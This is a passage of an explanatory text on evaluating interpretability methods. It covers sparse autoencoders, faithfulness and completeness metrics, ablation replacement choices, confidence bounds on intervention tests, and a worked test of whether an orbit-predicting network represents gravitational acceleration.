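With equally common features, the three weaker designs still accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 directions. When some features were rarer, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but they mostly found the most common features. This is a serious weakness because rare features may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

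The artificial task may be harder than the real one. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the autoencoders for Gemma used 80 to 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions. In an easier artificial test, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered the true features almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was well chosen. A method's success at recovering known features is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a language model, unless the two tasks are similarly difficult.

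Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Barez and colleagues describe the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which tests how well methods locate circuits and causal variables. For circuits, it combines faithfulness scores over several tasks, because nobody has a complete list of the right components for an ordinary language model. A high rank therefore shows that a method finds parts with strong effects, but not necessarily the true mechanism. For causal variables, the benchmark's developers found that a supervised search for directions did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

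### Separate scores for separate qualities

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting several qualities of an explanation separately, since an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

*Attribution faithfulness* here means the match between the importance a method assigns to a component and the effect of intervening on that component. It is narrower than faithfulness to the whole computation. Suppose a method gives an attention head importance scores of 5, 3 and 1 on three prompts, and deleting the head lowers the model's performance by 10, 6 and 2 points. The scores correlate perfectly with the effects, though they are only half as large.

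For a circuit, they also measure necessity and sufficiency:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (performance of the whole model)

sufficiency = (performance of the circuit alone) / (performance of the whole model)

In the four-neuron XOR network, the pair h₁, h₂ has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Barez and colleagues say circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. In Mahale's results, the number of failures depended heavily on the measure used. Only 13 of 3,960 analyses failed to produce an acceptable circuit under comprehensiveness, which is based on what happens when the circuit is removed, but 3,083 failed under sufficiency.

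*Completeness* is the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for. One measure uses the model's loss before and after researchers replace a layer's activations with the explanation's reconstruction of them:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer ablated − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer ablated − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction and to 10.0 with the layer ablated. The explanation then recovers 95% of the loss. If a gentler ablation raises the loss to only 3.0, the same explanation recovers only 60%.

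*Stability* is whether the finding still holds after changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed, a slightly different setting or a paraphrased prompt. *Human interpretability* is whether the explanation helps people. If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with it, its utility is 15 percentage points. Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring whether it helps people fix errors and whether different people understand it the same way. These studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability specialist may be useless to a doctor.

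### What to put in place of a deleted part

When researchers ablate a component, the value they replace its output with can determine the result. Suppose a model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" is u + v − 12, where u and v are the outputs of two components. u is 7 on prompts about Paris and 5 on prompts about Rome, while v is always 6 and so carries no information about the city. The table shows the preference on a Paris prompt after a change to either component.

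| Replacement | Preference after changing u | Preference after changing v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −6 | −5 |
| The component's average value | 0 | 1 |
| Its value on a Rome prompt | −1 | 1 |

Replacing with zero makes v look almost as important as u, but replacing v in either of the other ways has no effect. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model needs v's constant contribution, but it is the wrong test of whether v helps the model identify the city.

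The choice has large effects. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and replacement prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers should therefore name the replacement they used when they report a score, and ideally report scores for more than one replacement.

### How sure to be of a score

Researchers often test a few thousand interventions and report the average, without saying how far it might be from the true value. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy. The tester first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur. The tester then draws from them at random and gives each result a score between 0 and 1. After n tests, the observed average is within

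√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043.

This holds only if the tester fixes the number of tests beforehand. Someone who keeps checking the average and stops when it looks good will be overconfident. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 tests, its margin is about 0.095, more than twice the margin for a fixed number of tests. A more elaborate version narrows the interval when the results vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

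The method also lets testers run more of the tests that are likely to fail without distorting the average. Suppose the claim covers a rare kind of swap that should make up 10% of tests, but the tester uses it in 40%. Each result from a rare swap then gets a weight of 0.25, and every other result gets a weight of 1.5. The weighted average still estimates the result for the original mixture.

A researcher who tests many components also needs to correct for the number of tests. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them mattered and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, about seven would appear to matter by chance.

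Asiaee's results also show why the tester has to specify the interventions. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Asiaee kept the 256 most variable of the 512 neurons in one layer, then compared the reduced network with the original by swapping activations between pairs of images. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. These figures measure fidelity under different interventions, so neither is the reduced network's true fidelity.

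A narrow interval doesn't solve the problem of identification either. Asiaee tested GPT-2 circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on the task of naming the right person. Restoring each circuit's normal activations recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour, and the method certified all of them above 90%. The scores were precise, but they gave little reason to prefer one circuit to another. Asiaee says the method can't establish that the quantity it estimates was the right one to choose.

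### Does this network represent gravitational force?

Suppose a network predicts a planet's next position from its past ones, as in the orbit experiments, and someone claims that it represents gravitational force. This could mean that a probe can recover the force, that the network uses the force to make predictions, or that it has learned a law that holds for other suns. A testable version is that certain directions in the fourth layer encode the planet's acceleration towards the Sun, and that later layers use this value to calculate the next position. It specifies acceleration rather than force because force also depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from orbits.

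The tester should first try the whole procedure on two networks with known mechanisms, one that calculates the acceleration and uses it to update the planet's motion, and another that fits an ellipse and moves the planet along it. If the procedure finds a working representation of acceleration in both networks, or in neither, it can't settle the claim about the trained network.

A probe would add evidence that the layer contains the acceleration. The tester would train it on some orbits and test it on orbits of different shapes. As controls, the tester would train the same kind of probe on the raw positions and on a copy of the network with random weights. Unless the probe did better on the trained network than on both controls, there would be no evidence that training had produced the representation. If the probe failed altogether despite plenty of data, the claim about directions would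 be false, though the network might still encode the acceleration another way.

A probe that successfully reads acceleration from a layer might only be subtracting positions that the layer holds, as with Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network. An intervention can check whether the network itself uses the supposed acceleration directions. Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) on a circular orbit, in units where the Sun's pull at a distance of 1 is 1, and the network correctly predicts that its next x, after a time step of 0.2, will be 0.980. The tester then runs the network on a planet at (0.71, 0), where the pull is twice as strong, and copies the activity along those directions into the first run. If the network uses this activity as acceleration, the extra pull of 1 should reduce the predicted x by 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, to 0.940.

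| What the directions hold | Next x after the swap |
|---|---|
| The acceleration, which later layers use | 0.940 |
| A mixture of positions that lets the probe calculate the acceleration | 0.973 |
| Something that later layers ignore | 0.980 |

The middle figure assumes that the layer stores the previous, current and predicted positions on the same scale, and that the output copies the predicted position. The probe then calculates (next − 2 × now + previous)/0.04. The smallest change that doubles this value moves the predicted position by only a sixth of 0.04. A result near 0.973 or 0.980 would therefore count against the claim.

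The tester should also set the acceleration to zero, which should make the network predict that the planet continues in a straight line, with a next x of 1.020. This test guards against the illusion in the three-neuron network, where the swap worked but deletion had no effect. If deletion has no effect here, either the claim is false or another part of the network can do the same job, and the tester would have to look for that part.

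Random controls test whether the effect is specific to these directions. The tester would make changes of the same size along random directions in the same layer. If many of these changes also moved the planet towards the Sun by about 0.04, the supposed acceleration directions would have no special role.

To test whether the representation works for unfamiliar suns, the tester could train a network on suns of many masses, leaving out one range, and give it enough past positions to infer each sun's pull. The probe and the swaps should also work for the omitted masses. If they don't, the broad claim about gravitational force is false, but the narrower claim about acceleration around familiar suns may still be true.

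Finally, the tester would score each quality separately. For faithfulness, the tester would compare the predicted and observed shifts over many randomly chosen swaps and report a confidence interval. For completeness, the tester would measure how far deleting the directions moves the planet's next x. A value of 1.000, halfway between 0.980 and 1.020, would mean that the directions carry about half of gravity's effect. For human understanding, physicists who had read the account should predict the network's errors on new orbits better than physicists who hadn't. For stability, the tester would train ten copies from different starting weights. If only four passed, the claim could still be true of those four, but the tester couldn't assume it was true of the next network trained the same way.
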